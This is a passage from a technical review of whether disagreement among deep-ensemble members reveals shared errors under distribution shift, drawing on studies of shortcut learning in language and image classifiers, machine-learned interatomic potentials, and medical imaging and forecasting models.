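| 80% | 20% | 5.8% | 67% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 23% | 77% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.001% | 5% | 95% |

When most networks learn the shortcut, adding members to an ensemble makes the majority vote less accurate but makes disagreement, which warns of the error, more likely. If each member independently has an 80% chance of being wrong, a majority of eleven is right only 1.2% of the time, but all eleven agree on the wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. At 99%, adding members helps only slowly, and an ensemble would need 69 of them to have an even chance of including at least one that disagrees.

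The fall in accuracy is consistent with the guarantee for the Brier score. If each member is certain of its answer, the expected Brier score at 80% is 1.6 for one member and 1.34 for the average of five (lower is better). The average is less confident in the wrong answer than a typical member, but it still usually gives the wrong answer.

Two rows of this table are close to the HANS results, where mean accuracy was 19% when the subject and object swapped places and 1% on passives. Five runs drawn at random will all be wrong on at least 35% of the swapped sentences (0.81⁵) and at least 95% of the passives (0.99⁵). These are minimums because the correct answers may be concentrated on a few easy sentences, in which case the runs would all be wrong on more of the rest. For the first row of the HANS table, the minimum is only 5%, so disagreement between runs could flag most of those errors.

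A dissenting vote doesn't prove that a shortcut has failed, because pairs of runs also disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary MNLI sentences. The calculation also uses only the members' final answers. Members that all choose "entailment" may still give it different probabilities, and those differences could provide some warning.

### When the training data leave the choice open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for the scatter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training domain. The training data then do not favour a model that uses the shortcut over one that doesn't, and details such as the seed determine which one emerges.

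They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training domain has to use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. If a doctor used information that is missing from the photograph, a classifier that ignores the ink will be less accurate on the training data than one that uses it. We should expect the networks to learn to use the ink whatever their seed, and to agree with each other even when the ink is absent or misleading.

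To test the effect of the seed, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five larger BERT networks from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. All 100 fine-tuned networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores on HANS and other difficult tests varied far more. The pretraining seed also mattered, since networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to score higher or lower as a group. An ensemble fine-tuned from a single pretrained network therefore omits part of the variation, and its members share any errors caused by weaknesses from that network's pretraining.

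Accuracy on the ordinary test, MNLI, barely predicted which runs would do better on HANS (rank correlation 0.07, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). Scores on tests of different weaknesses were also only weakly correlated, so a run that avoided one shortcut could easily rely on another. This makes it hard to choose one reliable run, but it is useful for an ensemble, because which members disagree with the rest may depend on which shortcut fails.

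Disagreement can also help identify the shortcut. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of one BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The largest pattern in their differences accounted for 22% of the variation. At its extremes, it separated copies that followed stereotypes about jobs from copies that did not, for instance by whether they treated "a woman" and "a mechanic" as incompatible. An engineer who read the sentences on which the copies differed most could have noticed this pattern without knowing what to look for.

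### Why every seed may take the same shortcut

Underspecification explains how seeds can differ, but even when the data allow several solutions, training may find the same one almost every time. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied one cause, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it as accurately as possible. The classifier needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes form five alternating bands along the feature's values. In one dataset, each example had one feature of the first kind and 49 of the second, any one of which was enough to predict every label.

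To find out which features the trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even though networks trained without the simple feature learned to use the banded ones well.

The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and four standard image networks used only the digit. One of these networks could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on them alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

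A theorem in the paper explains why a new seed may not help. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simple one-piece feature, a three-band feature and random noise. After a few steps, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the banded feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs. The result holds with probability close to one over the random start and the data sample, so almost every member of an ensemble would rely on the simple feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a different simplified problem.

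Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, using two datasets on which a single network was right about 75% of the time. In the first, all the features were banded and equally simple. Different seeds learned different features, and averaging raised accuracy by about 15% with five members and 20% with ten. The second dataset had banded features that predicted the label perfectly and one simple feature that was uninformative for half the examples. A classifier that used only the simple feature would be right on the informative half and on half of the rest, which is 75%. Every network learned the simple feature, and ensembles of three, five and ten members stayed at 75% because the members misclassified the same examples.

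Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the data determine the answer. The second dataset contained everything needed for perfect accuracy, yet the members still shared a large error. However, these datasets are artificial, with a sharp difference between simple and complex features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains failures on real data. It could explain why nearly every run failed on passives in HANS, but nobody has measured how simple the shortcut is there in this sense.

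Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), examines the cases in between. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of N backgrounds. With N = 1, a network only needs to memorise ten backgrounds to identify every training digit. A larger N makes this shortcut harder to learn. At test time, Hidayat swapped the sets of backgrounds between digits, so relying on the background gave the wrong answer.

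| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With fewer backgrounds, nearly all predictions followed the background, and averaging did not help. With 32 or more, a single network was already above 91%. The large gain at N = 8 has a 95% interval from 8 to 27 percentage points, and the share of predictions that matched the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. This fits how voting works, since it helps when the shortcut misleads only a minority of members, although with ten classes the right answer can sometimes win with less than half the votes.

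These networks trained on squared error. The gain from averaging disappeared with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification: Hidayat's figures imply that at N = 8, accuracy was about 38% for one network and 37% for the average of eight. Larger networks also kept relying on the backgrounds at higher N. The thesis uses one synthetic dataset and measures accuracy rather than disagreement, but it is evidence that changing the loss or the network's size can determine whether averaging overcomes the same shortcut.

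### Training members to differ

If networks trained from independent seeds tend to learn the same feature, one remedy is to add a loss term that rewards differences between members. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a single network whose several output layers, called heads, act as the members. Every head learns to predict the training labels. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new source to be statistically independent of one another.

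Independence is a better goal than maximum disagreement. Suppose the new photographs show cows and camels each equally often on grass and on sand. A head that recognises the animal and a head that recognises the ground will agree on half the photographs, and one head's answer will not help predict the other's. Maximising disagreement would instead favour two heads that always give opposite answers. Both could be using the ground, with one reversing its answer on the new photographs.

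Averaging heads that have learned different features would be a mistake. If one head relies on the animal and the other on the ground, and both are confident, their average prediction for a cow in the desert is fifty-fifty. Lee and colleagues instead ask a person to label the inputs on which the heads differ most, then keep the head that gets the most right. Krogh and Vedelsby also used disagreement to choose what to label, but Lee and colleagues use the new labels only to select a head. They use two heads and 16 labels by default, though one label was sometimes enough.

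When the shortcut predicted every training label, this method did better with four labels from the new source than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by more than 15% when the researchers tuned it without labels for the backgrounds.

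The gains depend on unlabelled inputs from the new source and someone to label a few of them. The method also requires at least two different functions that fit the training data well. It would not remove a structural failure like the ink marks, since a head that ignored the ink would fit the training labels less well. If all the new photographs still showed cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and ground heads would always agree, so nothing would lead the heads to learn both features.

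Other methods do not use inputs from the new source. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) trains image classifiers to rely on different parts of the same picture. It computes a saliency map for each member, which shows how much each region contributes to the prediction, and adds the average similarity between the maps to the loss. This improved the detection of unfamiliar images on several benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial distortions, however, accuracy was 67.96%, compared with 67.74% for an ordinary deep ensemble, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats.

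The members' predictions also remained about as strongly correlated as in the ordinary ensemble (59.3 against 58.9 on CIFAR-10 and 93.8 against 93.7 on ImageNet), so using different image regions evidently did not make the members behave very differently. Distorted photographs do not test shortcuts specifically, so the method might help more when the shortcut is in a separate part of the image, such as the background.

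*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates shifted inputs by blurring each satellite or aerial image with probability 0.3 during training. All the heads of a single network learn the correct labels on the clean images, while the loss rewards them for disagreeing on the blurred ones. This needs no data from the new source, but the designer has to choose the alteration in advance. Blurring a photo of a cow on grass, for example, would not separate the cow from the grass.

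*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) tests how members that seek disagreement behave when a shortcut in the training images is missing at test time. On images of a digit the networks had never seen, members trained with a perfect shortcut almost always disagreed with full confidence. With a weaker shortcut, their predictions were about as vague as with no shortcut. With five members, though, the weaker shortcut caused more disagreement than no shortcut and less than the perfect one. The members generally disagreed less on new images of the familiar digits, also without the shortcut, which suggests that they had learned other features too.

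Forced disagreement can therefore give the clearest warning when a shortcut is perfect, which is where Hidayat's ordinary ensembles failed. But stronger shortcuts also lowered accuracy on familiar digits once the shortcut was gone. An engineer could use the ensemble to find which images needed a label, but its averaged predictions would still be poor.

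## Models of atomic forces used on new structures

Each label takes a lot of computation because it comes from a quantum-mechanical calculation, so materials scientists routinely label the inputs on which an ensemble's members disagree. They also monitor the disagreement during simulations to judge whether to trust results that would take too much computation to check. For small structures, the quantum calculation supplies the true answer, so researchers can measure how well the disagreement matches the error as they move away from the training data.

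### Why the spread stands in for the error

An interatomic potential takes the positions of a group of atoms and returns their total energy. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves. A simulation uses these forces to move every atom a tiny step, then recalculates the forces and repeats the process many thousands of times. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but is too slow for large systems or long simulations, so researchers run it on a few thousand small arrangements of atoms and train a network to reproduce the results.

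Most of these networks calculate the total energy by adding up one energy per atom, and each atom's energy depends only on its neighbours within a few ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). A network trained on cells of 64 atoms can therefore run on a million atoms. But a large simulation may produce local arrangements that the small cells never contained, such as a gap where an atom is missing, and it will keep running even if the forces there are wrong.

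Checking those forces would require the DFT calculation that the network was built to avoid, while computing the spread only requires running several networks. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) describe how a simulation program can use the network's forces while the spread stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the program runs DFT, adds the result to the training data and retrains. They also mention the risk that all members share a bias.

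### Four ways to make members differ

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk on carbon. Its 4,788 training and test configurations covered diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick). Most came from simulations of vibrating atoms at 300 to 1,500 kelvin. Only the single-layer graphene was also stretched and compressed, by up to 3%.

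They trained on 90% of the configurations and compared four ensembles of 100 members each. Every network had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. The table gives the typical errors on the other 10%, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

| Ensemble | How the members differ | Training runs | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Different starting weights | 100 | 6.16 | 4.95 |
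| Resampling | Different samples of the data, drawn with replacement | 100 | 9.20 | 3.35 |
| Dropout | Different random units switched off, about one in ten | 1 | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| Snapshots | Weights saved every 100 passes, late in training | 1 | 7.24 | 5.50 |

These errors are all within the expected accuracy of DFT itself, and no method stood out as best on the held-out data. Random starts, the ordinary deep ensemble, behaved almost exactly like snapshots, which need a hundredth of the training. The spread from resampling followed the errors most closely but was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect this is because many configurations are successive frames of one simulation. A sample that leaves out one frame probably includes another that is almost identical, so the ensemble members see much the same data.

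For the other three ensembles, the spread was on average about as large as the error, but the two were generally only weakly correlated. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the spread is a reliable proxy for accuracy on familiar configurations. Their results support using it to estimate the typical size of the error more than to identify the worst predictions.

### Stretched and compressed crystals

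They then increased and decreased the spacing of the atoms in three crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with those from DFT. The lowest point on the curve of energy against spacing gives a crystal's natural spacing, and the curvature there reflects the crystal's stiffness.

For graphene and graphite, the predictions were accurate near the natural spacing, and the DFT values fell within one spread of the average. Farther out, the error often grew faster than the spread. For diamond, most of the DFT values lay outside the band in all four ensembles, and the energy curve did not have the expected bowl shape. It levelled off instead of rising when the lattice was wider than normal, which would mean diamond hardly resists stretching. The predicted vibration frequencies of diamond were also wrong. The DFT values were often outside the bands, even though the bands were wide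 in several places.

Diamond made up 843 of the 4,788 configurations, so it was not a new material for these networks. To see what was new, Kurniawan and colleagues compared the atoms' surroundings, which the network receives as 51 numbers per atom, calculated from the distances and angles to its neighbours. They found the two directions in which these numbers varied most across the training data and plotted every atom on the plane defined by those directions. Together, the two directions accounted for 98% of the variance.

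Atoms from strongly compressed graphene and graphite fell outside the main cluster of training points, at the same spacings where the predictions departed from DFT. For diamond, hardly any of the test atoms overlapped with the training data. One likely reason is that vibration lengthens some bonds and shortens others, whereas the test lengthened or shortened all of them together. A 10% increase in diamond's spacing raises its volume by a third.

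A plot like this needs no DFT calculations, so one can make it before trusting a simulation. But it shows only two of the 51 directions, so an atom can lie in the middle of the cluster and still have surroundings unlike any in the training data. The training data vary little in the other 49 directions and may constrain the network least there, as with the second input in the two-weight linear model.

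### A spread that shrinks as the error grows

Under stronger compression, the spread was no longer even a rough guide to how far a crystal was from the training data. It rose slightly as each crystal left the training domain, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing, so a slightly compressed crystal and a severely compressed one could have the same spread. This pattern appeared in all four ensembles and all three crystals, although in graphene and graphite it appeared only when Kurniawan and colleagues extended the test to 20%.

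The tanh units may partly explain the overconfidence outside the training domain, since their outputs level off far from the data. Kurniawan and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of the resampled ensemble for graphene. At a lattice spacing of 2.0 ångströms, far outside the training data, the units' outputs were close to their limits and the spread was small. At 2.3 ångströms, the outputs varied more and the spread was larger. But the outputs were also close to their limits near the natural spacing, where the network had plenty of data, so the researchers consider levelling off only a partial explanation. They also trained SchNet, a network with a different design, on the same data. It was also overconfident outside the training domain, and its spread sometimes levelled off.

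They also suggest that the members lack the information to produce meaningfully different predictions. This explanation seems incomplete, because in a linear model missing information leaves the members free to differ. Something the members share, such as their design or the way they encode the atoms' surroundings, must push them towards the same answer.

The width of the band depended partly on the dropout rate, an engineering choice. Raising the rate above 10% widened the band for stretched diamond but did not change the error or the spread much under compression. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the curve.

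### How many spreads to the truth

How much the spread understates the error varies greatly between materials. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, tested ensembles of eight members with different seeds on four systems, including an aluminium surface, liquid water and a benzene molecule. The tests included higher temperatures or energies than the training data. For each system, they calculated the multiple of the spread that would cover 90% of the force errors and the multiple that would cover all of them.

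| System | Multiple for 90% of errors | Multiple for all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene | 1.4 | 8.2 |

If the errors followed a normal distribution whose standard deviation was the spread, a multiple of 1.64 would cover 90% of them. The benzene ensemble was therefore not overconfident, while the other two were badly overconfident. For water, no multiple of the spread could cover 90% of the errors, because the members predicted exactly the same wrong values for some forces. The benzene ensemble also used a different network design, so its better result could be due to either the material or the design.

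The fourth system was simple enough to show the shared error directly. It had two atoms, whose energy depends only on the distance between them, and the networks learned this relationship from ten examples. Beyond the longest distance in the data, all eight members deviated from the true curve in much the same way, predicting energies that were too low with tanh units and too high with ReLU units.

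Kahle and Zipoli then gave every unit a randomly chosen type. The members now differed more at long distances, and they shared less of their error. But they all still made the curve too shallow at distances shorter than any in the data.

Variety among the members does not always help. Zhu and colleagues built an ensemble of ten networks for a flexible, drug-like molecule and gave seven of them different settings, such as size. The spread increased but identified large errors no better. Mixing the types of unit probably worked for the two atoms because the type of unit caused much of the shared error.

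### Silicon learned from the liquid

A liquid is an appealing training set because its atoms pass through a huge variety of arrangements. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on liquid silicon at 2,000 kelvin and five densities. The networks were equivariant, meaning that their predicted forces rotate with the atoms. They then tested the networks on silicon's eight known crystal phases, on crystals with a missing or an extra atom, and on a surface.

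The members already shared most of their errors on new samples of the liquid: the correlation between two members' errors averaged 0.85. If the members are equally accurate and their errors average zero over the test set, averaging can remove at most 15% of the squared error, however many members there are. The typical error of the average is then √(0.85/0.15), or about 2.4, times the spread. Training the networks on different samples gave a correlation of 0.88, so it did not make them more independent.

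On the crystals, the error reached about five times the spread. Some results were still useful. The predicted pressure at which diamond-type silicon changes phase was 12.0 ± 3.1 gigapascals, compared with 10.4 from DFT. But the ensemble predicted the wrong crystal to be the most stable. Its energies for removing an atom or inserting an extra one were also wrong by about 1 electronvolt, and the DFT values fell outside the band.

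Lu and colleagues also found that the spread and the error were hardly related. As the atoms around a vacancy settled into their final positions, the spread changed by more than a factor of two while the error stayed at about 1 electronvolt. Two of the crystals had similar spreads, around 2 meV per atom, but the predicted energies were fairly accurate for one and much less accurate for the other. Along some paths, the spread fell as the error rose.

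The largest spread on the liquid test data was also about 2 meV per atom. A program that retrained whenever the spread exceeded this value would have retrained in all the cases discussed, including those the ensemble already predicted well. That is safe, but it limits the ensemble to the material it was trained on.

### Ranking errors and choosing new data

Ensembles look better in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023), which compares them with three methods that need only one network. In the first, the network predicts the variance of its own error. In the second, evidential regression, it also predicts how uncertain that variance is. The third fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the network's internal signals on the training data and measures how unusual a new input's signals are.

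None of the single-network methods consistently did better than the ensemble. In one test, the networks were trained on 78 shapes of the ammonia molecule with energies up to 5 kilocalories per mole, then predicted the forces for shapes with energies up to 100 kilocalories per mole. The ensemble and the Gaussian mixture both ranked the errors well. In simulations run with the networks, 50% of the ensemble's runs stayed physically reasonable, compared with 42% for evidential regression, 33% for the mixture and 25% for the predicted variance.

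Each method then chose new shapes to calculate with DFT. After two rounds and 40 new shapes, only the ensemble accurately predicted the energy needed to turn the molecule inside out. The share of simulations that were stable rose most for the mixture, by 52 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 to 40 for the others.

This is good evidence for using ensembles, but only part of it concerns the spread. Tan and colleagues attribute some of the ensemble's stability to averaging, which makes its predictions more accurate. They also built the ammonia and silica-glass test sets by searching for structures with high estimated uncertainty. Such a search is likely to miss structures on which the members agree but are all wrong.

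The ranking results are compatible with the failures on silicon. When test energies range from 0 to 100, a spread that merely grows with distance from the training data will rank most errors correctly, but it may still fail to distinguish two crystals about equally far from that data. Zhu and colleagues also found that the spread rose when they trained at 300 kelvin and tested at 1,200, but catching nearly all the large errors required sending most of the configurations to DFT.

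A threshold also causes problems when simulations differ in size. Suppose one atom in 10,000 exceeds it even in an ordinary crystal. A cell of 100 atoms then triggers a false alarm 1% of the time, and a cell of 10,000 atoms 63% of the time.

Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, observed this with ensembles of two modern designs. In small cells of a nickel–aluminium crystal, disagreement clearly revealed a missing atom. In larger cells, the highest disagreement on any one atom of a perfect crystal rose to a level similar to that of a small cell with a missing atom. Taking the mean over all atoms avoided that increase but diluted the signal from the missing atom.

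The flagged atoms in large perfect crystals did have unusual surroundings and large force errors, but these crystals were a poor choice of training data. Adding perfect crystals of 500 atoms lowered the highest variance in such crystals by only about 0.0001 (eV/Å)². Adding smaller cells with a missing atom lowered the highest variance in defective crystals by about 0.01 (eV/Å)² and took less computation. Lortaraprasert and colleagues suggest that the training loss gives too little weight to a few badly predicted atoms because it averages over all atoms.

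### Rescaling the spread after training

If the spread is too small, one remedy is to multiply it by a constant fitted on held-out data. Suppose four held-out structures have spreads of 1, 2, 2 and 4 meV and errors of 2, 3, 5 and 8 meV. The errors are 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 2 times the spreads. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best constant is the root mean square of these ratios, √4.125, or about 2.0. Tan and colleagues used a more flexible version that multiplies the variance by one constant and adds another, but they still fitted both constants on validation data.

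The next table applies the factor of 2 to an invented crystal whose spread first rises and then falls, as it did for compressed carbon.

| Structure | Spread (meV) | Rescaled spread (meV) | Error (meV) | Error ÷ rescaled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the held-out data | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Slightly compressed | 5 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Strongly compressed | 3 | 6 | 60 | 10 |

Rescaling the spread works for the first row but not the third. A factor of 20 would be right for strong compression, but it would raise the first row's spread to 40, ten times that row's error. No constant factor can correct the order of the spreads either, so the prediction for the slightly compressed crystal will always look less certain than the one for the strongly compressed crystal. The held-out data determine the ratio of error to spread only for similar structures, and outside the training domain the shared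 error and the spread can grow at different rates. Kahle and Zipoli therefore advise calibrating the threshold for each system and network design.

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) tested rescaling error bars on two large potentials that cover many materials. They estimated uncertainty with methods that need less computation than deep ensembles, including shallow ensembles, in which several small output networks share one large trained network. They set the scaling factor by conformal prediction, which makes the error bars cover a chosen share of the held-out errors, such as 90%.

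They then compared the stated and actual coverage at every confidence level. The area between the two curves is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst. For the shallow ensembles, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.086 on familiar materials. On seven datasets of molecules binding to surfaces, some of the methods averaged more than 0.35.

In the basic version, the shallow ensemble's uncertainty was negatively correlated with the error on four of the seven datasets, so it tended to be lower where the error was higher. With a better potential and more varied training data, this was true of only one dataset. Schmid and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the most difficult datasets made the correlations positive, but fine-tuning again requires some true answers from the new region.

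Researchers disagree about how much calibration can improve uncertainty estimates. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports cases in which calibrating the uncertainty made it less useful for choosing new training data, because calibration gave lower priority to the more uncertain examples. It concludes that calibration cannot correct a poor estimate. By contrast, *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports a method that improved the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error on data very different from the training set. Multiplying every spread by the same number would have left the correlation unchanged. The improvement levelled off after about 25 to 50 calibration configurations.

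A few dozen DFT calculations are feasible for many materials, provided the new structures are small enough and someone knows in advance which ones the simulation will reach. These calculations would also directly measure the ensemble's error on those structures, including any part that all its members share.

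## Medical models applied to new patient groups

True answers are often harder to get in medicine than in materials science, because they may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. Hospitals still want to use models that someone else trained on data from other patients and scanners. According to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), chest X-ray classifiers do about as well as radiologists on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but they give many wrong answers with as much confidence as correct ones.

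A common safeguard is to refer doubtful cases to a clinician and let the model handle the rest. With an ensemble, disagreement among the members can be used to identify the doubtful cases. In several of the studies below, disagreement rose on new patients or altered scans. For referral to work, disagreement also has to be high for the patients whose predictions are wrong.

### What the doctor never sees

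Suppose a hospital runs an ensemble on 1,000 scans and sends a doctor the 100 on which the networks disagree most.

| Members' predictions | Scans | Wrong predictions | Scans sent to the doctor | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ widely | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Differ slightly | 300 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agree | 600 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The doctor finds half of the 80 errors by reading a tenth of the scans, and would find 60 by reading 400. The last 20 are at the bottom of the list, so the doctor would find them only by reading nearly all the scans.

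Suppose a new scanner leaves a mark that all the members misclassify as disease, which adds 100 errors to the bottom row. The doctor still receives 100 scans and finds 40 errors among them, so the referred cases don't reveal the problem. The hospital would have to check some of the scans on which the members agree to notice it.

### A referral rule moved to a second dataset

A hospital can instead refer every case above a fixed level of disagreement, so the number of referrals can vary. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested such a rule on ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid. Their five networks started from the same pretrained weights but used different random seeds. A radiologist reviews any image with high mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. For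 the other images, the rule recommends a biopsy if the average predicted probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and leaves the middle range to the radiologist.

The rule was fixed on one dataset and applied unchanged to 614 images from another. The AUROC for distinguishing malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The disagreement threshold, set so that half the original images would pass, let through only 20.5% of the new ones. Including those in the middle range, 83.7% of the images went to the radiologist. Disagreement therefore gave a clear warning about the dataset as a whole, but most of the automation was lost.

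It was less reliable for individual images. Of the 94 images that passed and received a biopsy recommendation, 22 showed benign nodules. With a looser threshold, meant to pass 80% of images, 38% of the biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules, compared with about 5% on the original data. The second dataset contains a smaller share of cancers (38% of images against 71%), but that alone would have raised the figure only to about 17%. The rule also recommended biopsies for 22% of all benign nodules, up from 10%, even though the members' disagreement on these images was low.

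On the original data, the ensemble's plain confidence ranked errors better than mutual information did, as the image classifier results would suggest. Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as their main measure because they wanted to test disagreement.

When a fixed share of cases is referred, failures can be harder to notice. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested this with a single network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and estimates its own uncertainty. On the original dataset, referring the most uncertain 20% of photographs left no missed cases among the rest. On a second dataset, the network missed 616 of about 844 cases of the disease. Referring the most uncertain 20% still left 519 missed cases, more than the roughly 493 that would have remained if 20% had been referred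 at random.

Agreement was more trustworthy in *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), which trained a varied set of models on 453 COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital and tested them on 4,018 at another. Accuracy approached 100% when the models agreed and was close to chance when they split evenly. Few of the errors can have been shared by all the models, so referring the cases with split votes would have worked well.

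### Forecasts of Alzheimer's disease

The most direct evidence of rising disagreement comes from Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*. Their model predicts a patient's diagnosis at the next visit (normal, mild impairment or dementia) from the records of earlier visits. It also generates possible five-year paths for a dementia rating, an orientation score and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in Alzheimer's. They trained it on ADNI, a long-running study with sites across the United States and Canada, and tested it on 300 patients from OASIS-3, a collection from a single research centre.

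| Measure | Epistemic uncertainty, OASIS-3 ÷ ADNI | Estimated noise, OASIS-3 ÷ ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia rating | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Orientation score | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Hippocampal volume | 1.47 | 1.09 |

This is the expected pattern for unfamiliar patients, which Abe and colleagues did not find for unfamiliar images.

However, the result does not strictly come from a deep ensemble. The paper's methods describe five members that differ only by seed, but Hariharan and colleagues then compared four ways of varying the members and chose bootstrap resampling because it produced the most varied internal signals. Each member therefore trained on its own random sample of the patients, and the factors in the table combine the effects of the seed and the data. In the models of atomic forces, resampling had also changed how well the spread followed the error.

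To calculate the epistemic part, they draw 40 future paths from each member, take the variance of all 200 values at a given visit, and subtract the members' average noise variance. If the noise term covers only the current visit, as the published formula suggests, some ordinary noise is counted as epistemic. For example, if a single member adds a random change with variance 1 at every visit, its paths have a variance of 2 after two visits, and subtracting the current visit's 1 leaves 1. The formula would count this as epistemic, although with only one member there is no disagreement to measure. The factors may therefore reflect ordinary noise as well as disagreement between members.

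The errors appear to have grown faster than the uncertainty. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct diagnoses over the three groups, fell from 88.3% to 74.9%, so the corresponding error rate more than doubled, from 11.7% to 25.1%. The comparison is loose because these errors are in the diagnosis, while the uncertainty is in the three measures, and the paper doesn't report errors in those measures for the new patients.

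A rise in average uncertainty helps decide which patients to refer only if it differs between patients. Hariharan and colleagues therefore checked whether uncertainty was higher for records with wrong diagnoses, and found a correlation of 0.34 between uncertainty and error. The most uncertain 30% of records contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses, about twice as many as a random 30% would.

If 75 of 300 records have a wrong diagnosis, a clinician who reviews the 90 most uncertain records will see about 46 of the errors. The 210 unreviewed records will still contain about 29, an error rate of 14%, which is slightly above the rate on the original patients. The study does not compare this with referral by a single network's confidence, so we can't tell how much the ensemble added.

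Six of the model's 28 inputs were also missing from OASIS-3, which lacks one set of memory and thinking tests and records only the total score of another. Hariharan and colleagues filled each gap with the ADNI average, so every new patient looks typical on those six inputs. This may reduce disagreement among the members, and the researchers describe the measured increase as a conservative lower bound. That is plausible but not certain, because severe dementia with average test scores is an unusual combination that might make the members disagree more. The missing scores probably also caused some of the errors.

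### Different seeds or different folds

Cross-validation, like bootstrap sampling, can mix the effects of seed and data in medical ensembles. Segmentation models outline an organ or tumour by labelling every point of a scan, and researchers commonly train them with nnU-Net. By default, this program splits the data into five folds and trains five networks, leaving out a different fold each time. This lets researchers estimate accuracy on unseen scans, but because the five networks are already trained, many also use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

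*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 segmentation studies and found that seven used the term "deep ensemble" for networks trained on different cross-validation folds. It then compared an ensemble of five such networks with an ensemble of five networks trained from different random seeds, using three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. Each network in the seed ensemble trained on all the training data, while each network in the fold ensemble trained on 80% of it.

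| Images | Members differ by | Mean error | Mean error after referral | Calibration error | Match with expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, MRI | Fold | 15.4 | 9.7 | 19.3 | 54.4 |
| Pelvis, MRI | Seed | 14.8 | 9.3 | 16.7 | 54.5 |
| Abdomen, CT | Fold | 6.5 | 4.6 | 19.6 | 50.3 |
| Abdomen, CT | Seed | 6.4 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 49.2 |
| Retina, photographs | Fold | 6.9 | 5.7 | 19.9 | 73.7 |
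| Retina, photographs | Seed | 6.8 | 5.5 | 17.9 | 72.9 |

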